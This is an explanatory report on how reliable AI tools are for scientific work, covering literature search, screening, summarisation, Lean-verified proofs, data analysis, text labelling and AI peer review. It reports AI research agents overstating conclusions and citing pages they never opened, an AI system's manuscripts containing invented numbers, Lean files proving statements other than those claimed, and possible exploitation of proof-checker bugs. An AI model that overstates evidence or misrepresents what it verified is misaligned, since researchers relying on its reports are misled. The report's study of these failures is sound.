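The writers of the one-paper questions made them hard on purpose, so these low scores don't mean that nine out of ten ordinary searches fail. They left out the main claims and the names of datasets, disguised the topic, and described details from places such as appendices. They also discarded questions that a simple rewording made easy. A researcher looking for a half-remembered paper usually knows at least its topic.

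The second score divides the number of correct papers a tool lists by the number of papers on the tool's list, the correct list or both. It also differs from recall, the share of correct papers found. If nine papers meet the conditions and a tool lists 20, including seven of the nine, its recall is 78%, but its score is 7/22, or 32%. Gusev and Bernal Neira's phrase "under a tenth" therefore describes recall only for the one-paper questions.

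They also report that searching full text clearly beat searching the open web. Four models averaged 5.4% on the one-paper questions with a full-text search tool and 4.0% with a web search, so both did badly.

Xiong and colleagues also ran models several times on the same question. This helped a good deal when the task was to find one paper, because a different search route sometimes led to it. It helped much less when the task was to find every matching paper, because repeated runs tended to miss the same ones. Getting the same list twice from the same tool is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

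Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured limitation is evidence about a particular model on a particular date, and that later models have often overcome such limitations within months. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra would score under 10%. But better models won't solve every search problem, because a model can't read an article that a website blocks it from accessing.

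### Screening papers and extracting data

In a systematic review, researchers screen the papers they find to decide which belong, then extract details such as sample sizes from those they keep. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested a task similar to screening by giving three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asking which ones made substantial use of the Spanish plume. The tools were Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads and that ran on Gemini 3.5.

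All three tools identified the 18 substantial articles. They also misclassified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, so only about 21% to 35% of the articles they kept were substantial. Reading only the articles a tool kept would reduce a researcher's reading from 102 articles to about 52 with the most selective tool, but only to about 84 with the least selective.

These errors are at least the safer kind, because a wrongly included article only takes some time to read, while nobody may ever look again at a wrongly excluded one. But 18 articles are too few to show that a tool can safely screen thousands, since a tool that misses 15% of relevant articles would still keep all 18 about 5% of the time.

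Reported accuracy for data extraction varies widely. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight specific questions with 86% to 98% accuracy. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found accuracy of 20% to 88% with three other models. Even high accuracy can leave many errors in a table. If each of eight details is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight will be right for only 66% of papers.

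According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, a review of 37 studies in health research found that 54% called AI promising for systematic reviews, 24% were neutral and 22% considered it unpromising. These percentages reflect expert opinion and don't measure how often the tools make errors. A study could call a tool promising even if a person still had to check all its work.

Gogovi recommends checking a random 25% of the details that a literature tool extracts from papers, sampled across different types of paper. This is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it leaves most errors uncorrected. If a table contains five wrong values, a 25% sample will find only one or two of them on average, and will miss all five about 24% of the time. Any number that strongly affects the result, such as the sample size of the largest trial, is worth checking separately.

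### What retrieval fixes

A model that answers from memory produces a reference a few characters at a time, choosing what is likely to come next. It may combine an author who works on the topic with a suitable title and journal, but nothing ensures that they belong to the same paper. Gogovi, relying on earlier studies, puts the error rate for bibliographic details at 30% to 50%. That range probably includes real papers cited with the wrong year or page numbers, so the share of completely invented references would be lower.

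A retrieval-based tool can copy the author, title and journal from a record it has found. In the Spanish plume test, the five tools named articles 120 times in total before the library login, and each was a real article from the list of 102. This is strong evidence that retrieval greatly reduces fabrication, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. A tool that invented 2.5% of its references would still produce 120 real ones in a row about 5% of the time. The evidence is also weakened by overlap, because several tools found the same articles and only 57 were different. If those 57 are the only independent cases, even a rate of 5% is possible.

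As explained earlier, a two-minute check is worthwhile if more than about 3.3% of references are false, but this test can't show whether current tools exceed that rate. This matters less because a researcher can use the two minutes to open the paper, which confirms that it exists and may also show whether it supports the claim.

An AI tool with retrieval can still miss relevant papers, and it may not read the ones it finds. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the records of two models that wrote research reports with web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In more than two-thirds of their reports, the models opened none of the cited pages.

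Luna worked mostly from the short extracts its search tool returned, typically fewer than 600 characters long. An extract that short may include a paper's main finding but leave out its limitations. Even when the model has the whole paper, it describes the paper in its own words, and nothing in the process ensures that the description matches the evidence.

### A misleading summary with real references

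For one of the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, the user asked the agent which of two ways of generating images looked more promising. Some models build an image from a sequence of small units called tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. Others, such as Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The agent chose the token-based approach.

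Its citations include the papers that introduced the image models Emu3, Show-o and Transfusion. All three papers exist, so a reader who looked up their titles would find nothing wrong. Opening the Emu3 paper might even increase the reader's confidence, because it reports that people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion.

But in a table in the same paper, Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automated test of how well images match their descriptions. The Transfusion paper, which describes a model that combines the two approaches, also contains results that limit the agent's conclusion. A fairer summary is that tokens match or beat diffusion in some comparisons, while diffusion and mixed systems remain competitive. A doctoral student who read only the agent's version might reject diffusion for a three-year project even though the evidence is mixed.

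A reader who checks only whether each source supports the claim would miss this problem, because the Emu3 paper does partly support it. The reader also has to look in the cited papers for evidence against the claim. The wording of the question may have contributed too, since Singha Roy and colleagues found that overstatement was more pronounced when the user asked the agent to choose between two options. Asking which results favour each approach would probably be safer than asking which approach is better.

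### Summaries that widen the conclusion

Overstatement also occurs when a model summarises a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who or what a result applies to, changed past-tense results to the present tense, or turned findings into recommendations.

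One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the trial's conclusion by describing the drug as an effective and safe treatment for them. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it added the claim about safety, which was not in the conclusion.

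In March 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee tested six newer models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B introduced a broader conclusion in its summaries of 71 of the other 80 abstracts. ChatGPT-4o did so for 48, DeepSeek for 29, ChatGPT-4.5 for 26, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 14.

Human experts did better than AI in a comparison of summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarize studies for other specialists. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the AI summaries as for the human ones. The AI summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so the comparison doesn't apply to Claude. It also doesn't apply to press officers, who may have more reason to exaggerate than specialist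 doctors do.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted matter more than others. One summary changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause more of a certain type of irregular heartbeat into a statement that it "does not". Many readers would barely notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged only whether the broader statements went beyond the original, not whether they were true. Still, the wording of a summary can affect what readers take from it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret general statements without numbers or qualifiers.

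When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion almost doubled. ChatGPT-4o's overgeneralisations rose from 48 to 61 in 100 summaries, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. Nobody knows why the instruction backfired, and Claude's result makes it risky to treat this as a general rule about AI.

### What later models do

Singha Roy and colleagues tested much newer models, but on long reports that combine many sources. An AI program picked out each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more, and severely overstated if it scores 4 or more.

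The table gives the results for the largest of the four question sets, with 63 to 65 reports from each system. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
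| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact percentages are less certain than the differences between the best and worst systems. Two people also scored 73 of the conclusions. When the AI judge gave a score of 3 or more, the first person agreed only 62% of the time. If that held for every system and the judge missed nothing, the rate would fall to about 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 58% for Gemini. The percentages also cover only a report's main conclusions, which are harder to get right than the many simpler statements it contains.

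The two studies don't show whether models have become more careful since 2025, because summarising one abstract is a different task from drawing a conclusion from dozens of documents, and the researchers counted different kinds of overstatement. But they suggest that researchers shouldn't choose a tool by its brand. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but in the 2026 test, both GPT-5.6 models overstated their conclusions much less often than either Claude model.

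Singha Roy and colleagues also reduced the problem by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents cited in the models' earlier reports, turning off web search, and telling them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone lowered the rate nearly as much. With the instructions but no documents, Sonnet 5's rate was 44%.

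This result seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfired. But Peters and Chin-Yee gave the models a general warning against inaccuracies, while Singha Roy and colleagues told them specifically how to adjust their conclusions. Newer models may also follow such instructions better. Researchers can apply this result by uploading the relevant papers and asking the tool to state the limits of each conclusion, though this doesn't help with relevant papers they didn't upload.

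### Language editing and translation

In language editing, the author has already decided what to say, so the main risk is that the tool changes it. Suppose a sociologist writes, "Parents in our sample who read to their children reported fewer behaviour problems," and an AI editor changes this to, "Reading to children reduces behaviour problems." The new sentence is shorter and clearer, but it claims that reading causes the improvement, omits that parents reported the behaviour problems, and extends the result to all children.

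Peters and Chin-Yee's error rates don't apply to editing, because editing, unlike summarizing, doesn't require leaving things out. Their three types of change are still worth checking for. An author can have a word processor mark every difference between the original and the edited version, then check verbs, numbers and words such as "may" and "some" especially closely. This takes little time, and the author is best able to notice a change in meaning.

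Translation is harder to check, since many people who need it can't fully judge the result. The translator may also have to specify something the original leaves open. Mandarin verbs have no past-tense form, so a translator working into English often has to choose between "the drug lowered blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure". Some authors check a translation by having another tool translate it back. That can expose a missing "not", but it may miss a wrong tense, because both English versions can become the same sentence in Mandarin. A bilingual colleague who knows the field is a better check for the abstract and the main conclusions.

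### Drafting claims and arguments

When AI drafts a literature review, it supplies the claims as well as the wording. Al Kalbani and colleagues had Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each write a synthesis of the 102 Spanish plume articles, guided by ten questions. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one, and judged them largely accurate but found little insight in them.

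The judgement about accuracy is credible because one expert, Schultz, had led the original review and knew the articles well. The judgement about insight is less reliable because both experts knew that they were reading AI-written text, and Schultz had already published his own interpretation of the same articles. The test would have been fairer if it had mixed in syntheses by human authors without telling the experts.

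The tools did somewhat better at proposing future research. All three suggested topics that went beyond the Spanish plume, but two also came close to the proposals in the original review. Al Kalbani and colleagues still advise researchers to treat an AI synthesis as a list of claims to verify, not as a draft.

To test how well AI can structure a review, Zhang and colleagues gave current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, the papers from expert surveys and asked them to sort each survey's papers into categories and subcategories. The models' schemes had about three levels, while the experts' had almost five. On ten of the surveys, two human annotators also sorted the papers, and their hierarchies were much closer to the expert's than the models' were. But in which papers they grouped together, leaving the levels aside, the models agreed with the expert more than the two annotators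 agreed with each other. Categorizing papers is largely a matter of taste, so a researcher shouldn't treat an AI's categories as either correct or mistaken.

Some systems now draft whole research papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, in an evaluation by Google's own researchers, nine human reviewers judged 33 papers by the company's ScientistTwo system to be on a par with accepted papers by people. They also cite a study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed an automated review, so readers can't assume that a professional-looking manuscript has sound claims. The results may both be right, since different systems wrote the papers in the two studies.

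Statements that nobody has done something before need particular care, because they depend on the search finding any earlier work. If one earlier study had done the same work and a tool had a 41% chance of finding it, the draft would contain a false claim of being first 59% of the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that automated novelty checks also missed earlier work when it was scattered across several papers or absent from the databases searched.

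### Reliability and checks by task

| Task | Measured reliability | Cheapest adequate check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers on the open web | 7% to 41% of 102 known articles | Search again with library access, then compare the list with the references in a recent review |
| Finding papers with a library login | 77% to 80% of the same articles | Look for missing journals and decades |
| Screening papers | Kept all 18 relevant articles, but also 40% to 79% of 84 marginal ones | Read what the tool keeps and a random sample of what it rejects |
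| Extracting data | 86% to 98% correct in one evaluation, 20% to 88% in another | Check a random sample and every value that strongly affects the result |
| Giving references from memory | Errors in 30% to 50% of bibliographic details, from earlier studies | Look up every reference |
| Giving references found by searching | All 120 were real | Open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim |
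| Drawing conclusions from several papers | 27% to 93% of main conclusions materially overstated, according to an AI judge | Search the cited papers for results that point the other way |
| Summarising one abstract | 14% to 71% of summaries broader than the original, for models tested in March 2025 | Compare the summary with the abstract's own conclusion |
| Editing language | No error rate from these tests | Review marked changes to verbs, numbers and qualifiers |
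| Translating | No error rate from these tests | Ask a bilingual colleague to read the abstract and conclusions |
| Drafting a literature review | Largely accurate but with little insight, according to two experts | Verify each claim and search separately for earlier work before claiming to be first |

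## Tests of AI on data, code, proofs and peer review

AI is easiest to trust in mathematics, where software can check every step of a formal proof. Data analysis is harder to check, because a faulty program may run normally and produce plausible numbers. Text labels and reviews of papers are even harder to check, because people have to judge them and experts often disagree.

### What a proof checker guarantees

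One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof, so a tool that is usually right may still be a poor prover. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) considers an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step proof without a mistake only about 0.004% of the time. Kontorovich wouldn't rely even on an AI that wrote 100 papers a day and got 99 of them right, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year with formally verified proofs. He advises the organisation that develops Lean, a tool for verifying proofs. But many mathematicians would understand his preference, since they build on each other's theorems and one error can spread.

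To use Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes the theorem, its definitions and its proof in a formal language. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Readers still have to trust Lean itself and check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

Kontorovich gives an example of how a formal statement can fail to capture the original problem. In a competition problem, the task is to find which integers have a certain property. A careless formal version requires only a proof that some set *S* contains exactly those integers. An AI can define *S* as "the integers with this property", which makes the proof trivial. Lean would accept it, but nobody would have learned which integers they are.

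### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP less than four hours apart, settling a problem that had been open for 47 years. The theorem implies that two similar-looking calculations on a square grid of numbers differ greatly in difficulty. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have many more products to add up, but the only difference is still that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign.

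There are fast methods for computing the determinant. A Computational Complexity post explains that Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid using only addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant *c*. This grows faster than any polynomial, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*. A later post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls the related P versus NP problem, which remains unsolved, the biggest open problem in mathematics.

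According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's paper on VP≠VNP comes with 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with about 440,000. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read all this code, because Lean has checked the steps. They can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses, including what counts as a method of calculation, how to count its steps and which number system the grid uses.

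Some mistakes in these definitions would be easier to notice than others. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But if the definition of a method didn't allow it to use an intermediate result more than once, the statement would be true but weaker than VP ≠ VNP, because it would rule out fewer methods. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only someone who read the definition would notice the mistake.

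### When the code and the paper differ

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before readers rely on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 Lean files (13%) did not state the theorem that their paper claimed, so the proofs in those files may be valid but prove a different statement.

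OpenAI also withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. A proof checker would have caught the error, because the step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before.

Later that month, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one. Lean can't make this comparison, so confidence that the two match depends on the AI's judgement, and copies of one model may make the same mistake.

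The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how to make the comparison much easier. Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a program called a comparator confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean users maintain. The theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2, also needs few definitions.

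Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem, ran the code himself. People had recently found bugs in Lean that an AI could in principle exploit to "prove" something false. Buzzard asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, and concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely. The time a person needs to check an AI's formal proof therefore depends much more on the statement and its definitions than on the length of the proof.

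Researchers can avoid many mismatches by settling the statement before an AI starts the proof. For example, in Lean's public benchmark for AI, reviewers check each new problem, and the comparator then checks the solutions automatically.

In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people translate ordinary proofs into Lean. Seven people each worked on six problems, three with any tools they liked and three with none. They had to get both the statement and the proof right. Using tools raised their chance of success by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50) but had no clear effect on how long they took. The participant who relied most on AI had little experience of Lean and solved only one of the six problems. This is one person's result, and the tools were older than today's coding agents,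 but it suggests that beginners may struggle to tell whether an AI's translation is right.

A verified proof can also be very hard to understand. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, could not read the paper without AI help. The Lean version gave her good reason to believe the theorem, but she needed several weeks of study with colleagues and an AI before she understood the proof well enough to explain it in a lecture.

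### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

No program can verify a data analysis as completely as Lean verifies a proof, because whether an analysis is right depends on what the data mean. Suppose a survey measures stress on a scale from 1 to 5 and records a missing answer as 9. The treatment and control groups have 100 people each, and in both groups the average among those who answered is 3. If ten people, all in the control group, skipped the question and an AI's code treats their nines as real answers, that group's average rises to 3.6. The treatment now appears to reduce stress by 0.6 points. The code runs without errors, and both averages look reasonable. A researcher would have to look at the highest score in the data, or read the code, to notice the problem.

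In other cases the averages are correct but the uncertainty is wrong. For example, a biologist might measure 50 cells from each of ten mice, five of which received a drug. An AI may treat the 500 cells as independent, although cells from the same mouse tend to be alike. If half of the variation between cells comes from differences between mice, its standard error will be about five times too small. A drug with no effect would then appear to have a statistically significant effect about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

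A good test of this code would be to simulate many experiments in which the drug does nothing and count how often the code reports a significant effect. Running it on a small file with a known average wouldn't expose the error, because the code calculates averages correctly.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 evaluation of the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Beel and colleagues, who carried out the evaluation, found that five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. Those failures were obvious, but the other seven experiments led to manuscripts, and four of these contained incorrect or invented numbers. The results show that code running successfully is weak evidence that the numbers in a paper are right, although seven manuscripts from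 an early system aren't enough to estimate how often today's agents make such mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark, SciIntegrity-Bench, in which 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. Its designers put AI systems in situations meant to test their research integrity, so the rate in ordinary analyses could be much lower.

### Auditing the records behind a paper

Some errors are almost impossible to find in a finished paper. Suppose an AI agent trains ten models that are all just guessing, tests each on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and reports only the best score. That score will be about 58% on average, even though each model's expected score is 50%. If the paper mentions only one model, a reader can't tell that its score is high because it was the best of ten. The reader would need the records of the agent's work to find the other nine.

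Liu and colleagues report that a language model auditor identified hidden methodological failures in AI-generated research with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% accuracy when it also had the workflow records. The 2025 version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gives lower average figures but breaks them down by type of problem.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
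|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Letting test data influence the model | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Reporting only flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Choosing the best of many results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

About half of the test cases contained the problem, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The AI did little better than that when it had only the paper. Human reviewers would probably struggle too, since they would lack the same information.

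The AI still raised many false alarms when it had the logs and code. It detected 83% of the cases in which test data had influenced the model, but wrongly flagged 22% of the others. If 10% of real projects had this problem, an audit of 1,000 projects would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag 198, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. Such an audit can help an editor decide where to look, but a person should confirm the problem before rejecting a paper.

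An audit is also impossible without records, and only a minority of researchers in the OUP survey kept them. Researchers who use agents for data analysis could ask them to save the code and results of every run, including runs left out of the paper.

### Labelling texts

Social scientists use language models to label large collections of text, for example to count how many newspaper articles are hostile to immigrants. Checking a label means reading the text, and even then two people may disagree about what counts as hostile. Researchers often check a model by labelling a sample themselves and reporting how often its labels match theirs. But a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that the study's conclusion is right.

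Suppose a political scientist collects 1,000 articles from each of two newspapers, and 20% of the articles in each are hostile. One model finds 90% of the hostile articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others in both newspapers. It labels 22% of each newspaper's articles as hostile, so the political scientist correctly concludes that the newspapers don't differ. A second model performs equally well on the first newspaper but wrongly flags 12% of the non-hostile articles in the second, perhaps because that newspaper often quotes hostile politicians to criticise them. It labels about 28% of the second newspaper's articles as hostile. The second model labels 91% of all the articles correctly, but its errors create a statistically significant gap of nearly six percentage points between two equally hostile newspapers.

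Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the model. If the instructions ask for articles that are "critical of immigration" instead of "hostile to immigrants", the model may flag more articles about housing policy, and one newspaper may publish more of those. Trying many versions also raises the chance of a false positive. A researcher who tried 20 combinations of model and prompt, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. The real chance would be lower, because all 20 versions label the same articles, but it could still be well above 5%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model and prompt before they look at the results, or by reporting the results of every version.

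Researchers can also correct for a model's errors, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. To measure how often two reviewers of a paper made the same criticism, they had GPT-5.4 label 65,704 pairs of comments as similar or not. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, the model recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3.2% of the others as similar.

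If *r* is the share of pairs that the model labels as similar, *s* is the share of similar pairs it recognises, and *f* is its false alarm rate, the true share is (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Kim and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers were similar, compared with 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers. These estimates imply that GPT-5.4 labelled about 6% of the human pairs and 21% of the AI pairs as similar. The correction nearly halved the human figure but hardly changed the AI one. False alarms matter most when researchers are counting something rare, because there are so many other cases to mislabel.

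The correction is only as accurate as the sample of human labels it uses. The reported percentages imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged three of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the sample. If it had wrongly flagged five, the estimate for human reviewers would have fallen from 3.4% to about 1%. AI reviewers would still have overlapped with each other much more than humans did, so that conclusion is fairly safe. In the newspaper example, the political scientist would need a separate sample for each newspaper, because applying one average error rate to both would leave a false difference between them.

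### Finding planted errors in papers

Testing whether AI can criticise a paper is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the paper's faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) therefore planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, then gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting information. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis needed. In another he removed the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

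| System | Planted errors found, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
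| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found no more errors, so an author who wants a second opinion should use a different model. Litvak cautions that differences of a few errors between systems aren't meaningful. Another group, which planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, found a similar maximum of 71.6%.

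All seven errors that no system found were omissions, which, like papers missing from a literature search, leave nothing on the page to check. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration and its assurance that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a careful reviewer might ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but none of the systems flagged the missing statements.

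Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, and at most a small share of them concerned the 71 planted errors it found. Some of the others may have identified real faults already in the papers, and some were probably wrong. An author who took two minutes to assess each comment would need about 1 hour 40 minutes per paper, which could be worthwhile before submitting an important one. The 11 systems in the table made 3,641 comments in all, so anyone who pooled them would have far more to read, though many would be duplicates.

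The scores are also somewhat uncertain because an AI judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. Real papers may also have a different mix of errors. If authors leave out important information more often than they miscalculate a percentage, AI reviewers may find a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

### How many of the criticisms are right

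In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms and missed errors. They built a checker in which GPT-5 looks for mistakes, then reviews its list to remove false ones. It considers only mistakes with a clear answer, such as a faulty formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table.

The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. The researchers examined each one and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematical mistakes, finding 66.7%, and worst on wrong cross-references, finding 53.8%.

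Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but some could mislead readers. One paper described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive. The checker had marked 62 of these as substantive, so an author who read only the warnings marked that way would have missed the other 24.

When Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers, it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of those were real, and the real ones made up 60% of all the mistakes in the papers, the average paper contained about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because the inserted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than real ones, and because the 60 papers in the precision test were unusual in that the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in each.

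The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag alone gives an editor little evidence about whether a paper is sound. The checker is more useful to authors, who can usually tell quickly whether a formula in their own paper is wrong.

### Reviews judged by 45 scientists

Besides finding errors that have a clear answer, a peer reviewer has to judge whether a study needed another experiment or whether a weakness matters. To evaluate these judgements, Kim and colleagues relied on 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours assessing human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked from the manuscript the human reviewers had seen and could also read supplementary files and code.

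The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from these reviews. They judged whether each one was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The table also shows how many criticisms passed all three tests. The best and worst human reviewers are the ones the scientists rated highest and lowest for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
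|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a higher percentage of its criticisms were worth acting on. Its reviews were not necessarily more useful overall. Each AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the AI, but it could also have raised the AI's percentages, because a reviewer who can make only five points will tend to choose the strongest. The scientists gave top marks on all three questions to 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 from GPT-5.2. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 to be at least as good as the best human 48.6% of the time.

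The scientists' ratings are also imperfect. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, though chance alone would produce most of that agreement. They agreed only 59.9% of the time on its significance. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, because the questionnaire asked about the AI reviewers specifically, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their ratings.

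Their written comments help explain why some criticisms were false or unhelpful. The most common complaint, made 54 times, was that the AI didn't know the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who assessed this criticism explained that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such details internal.

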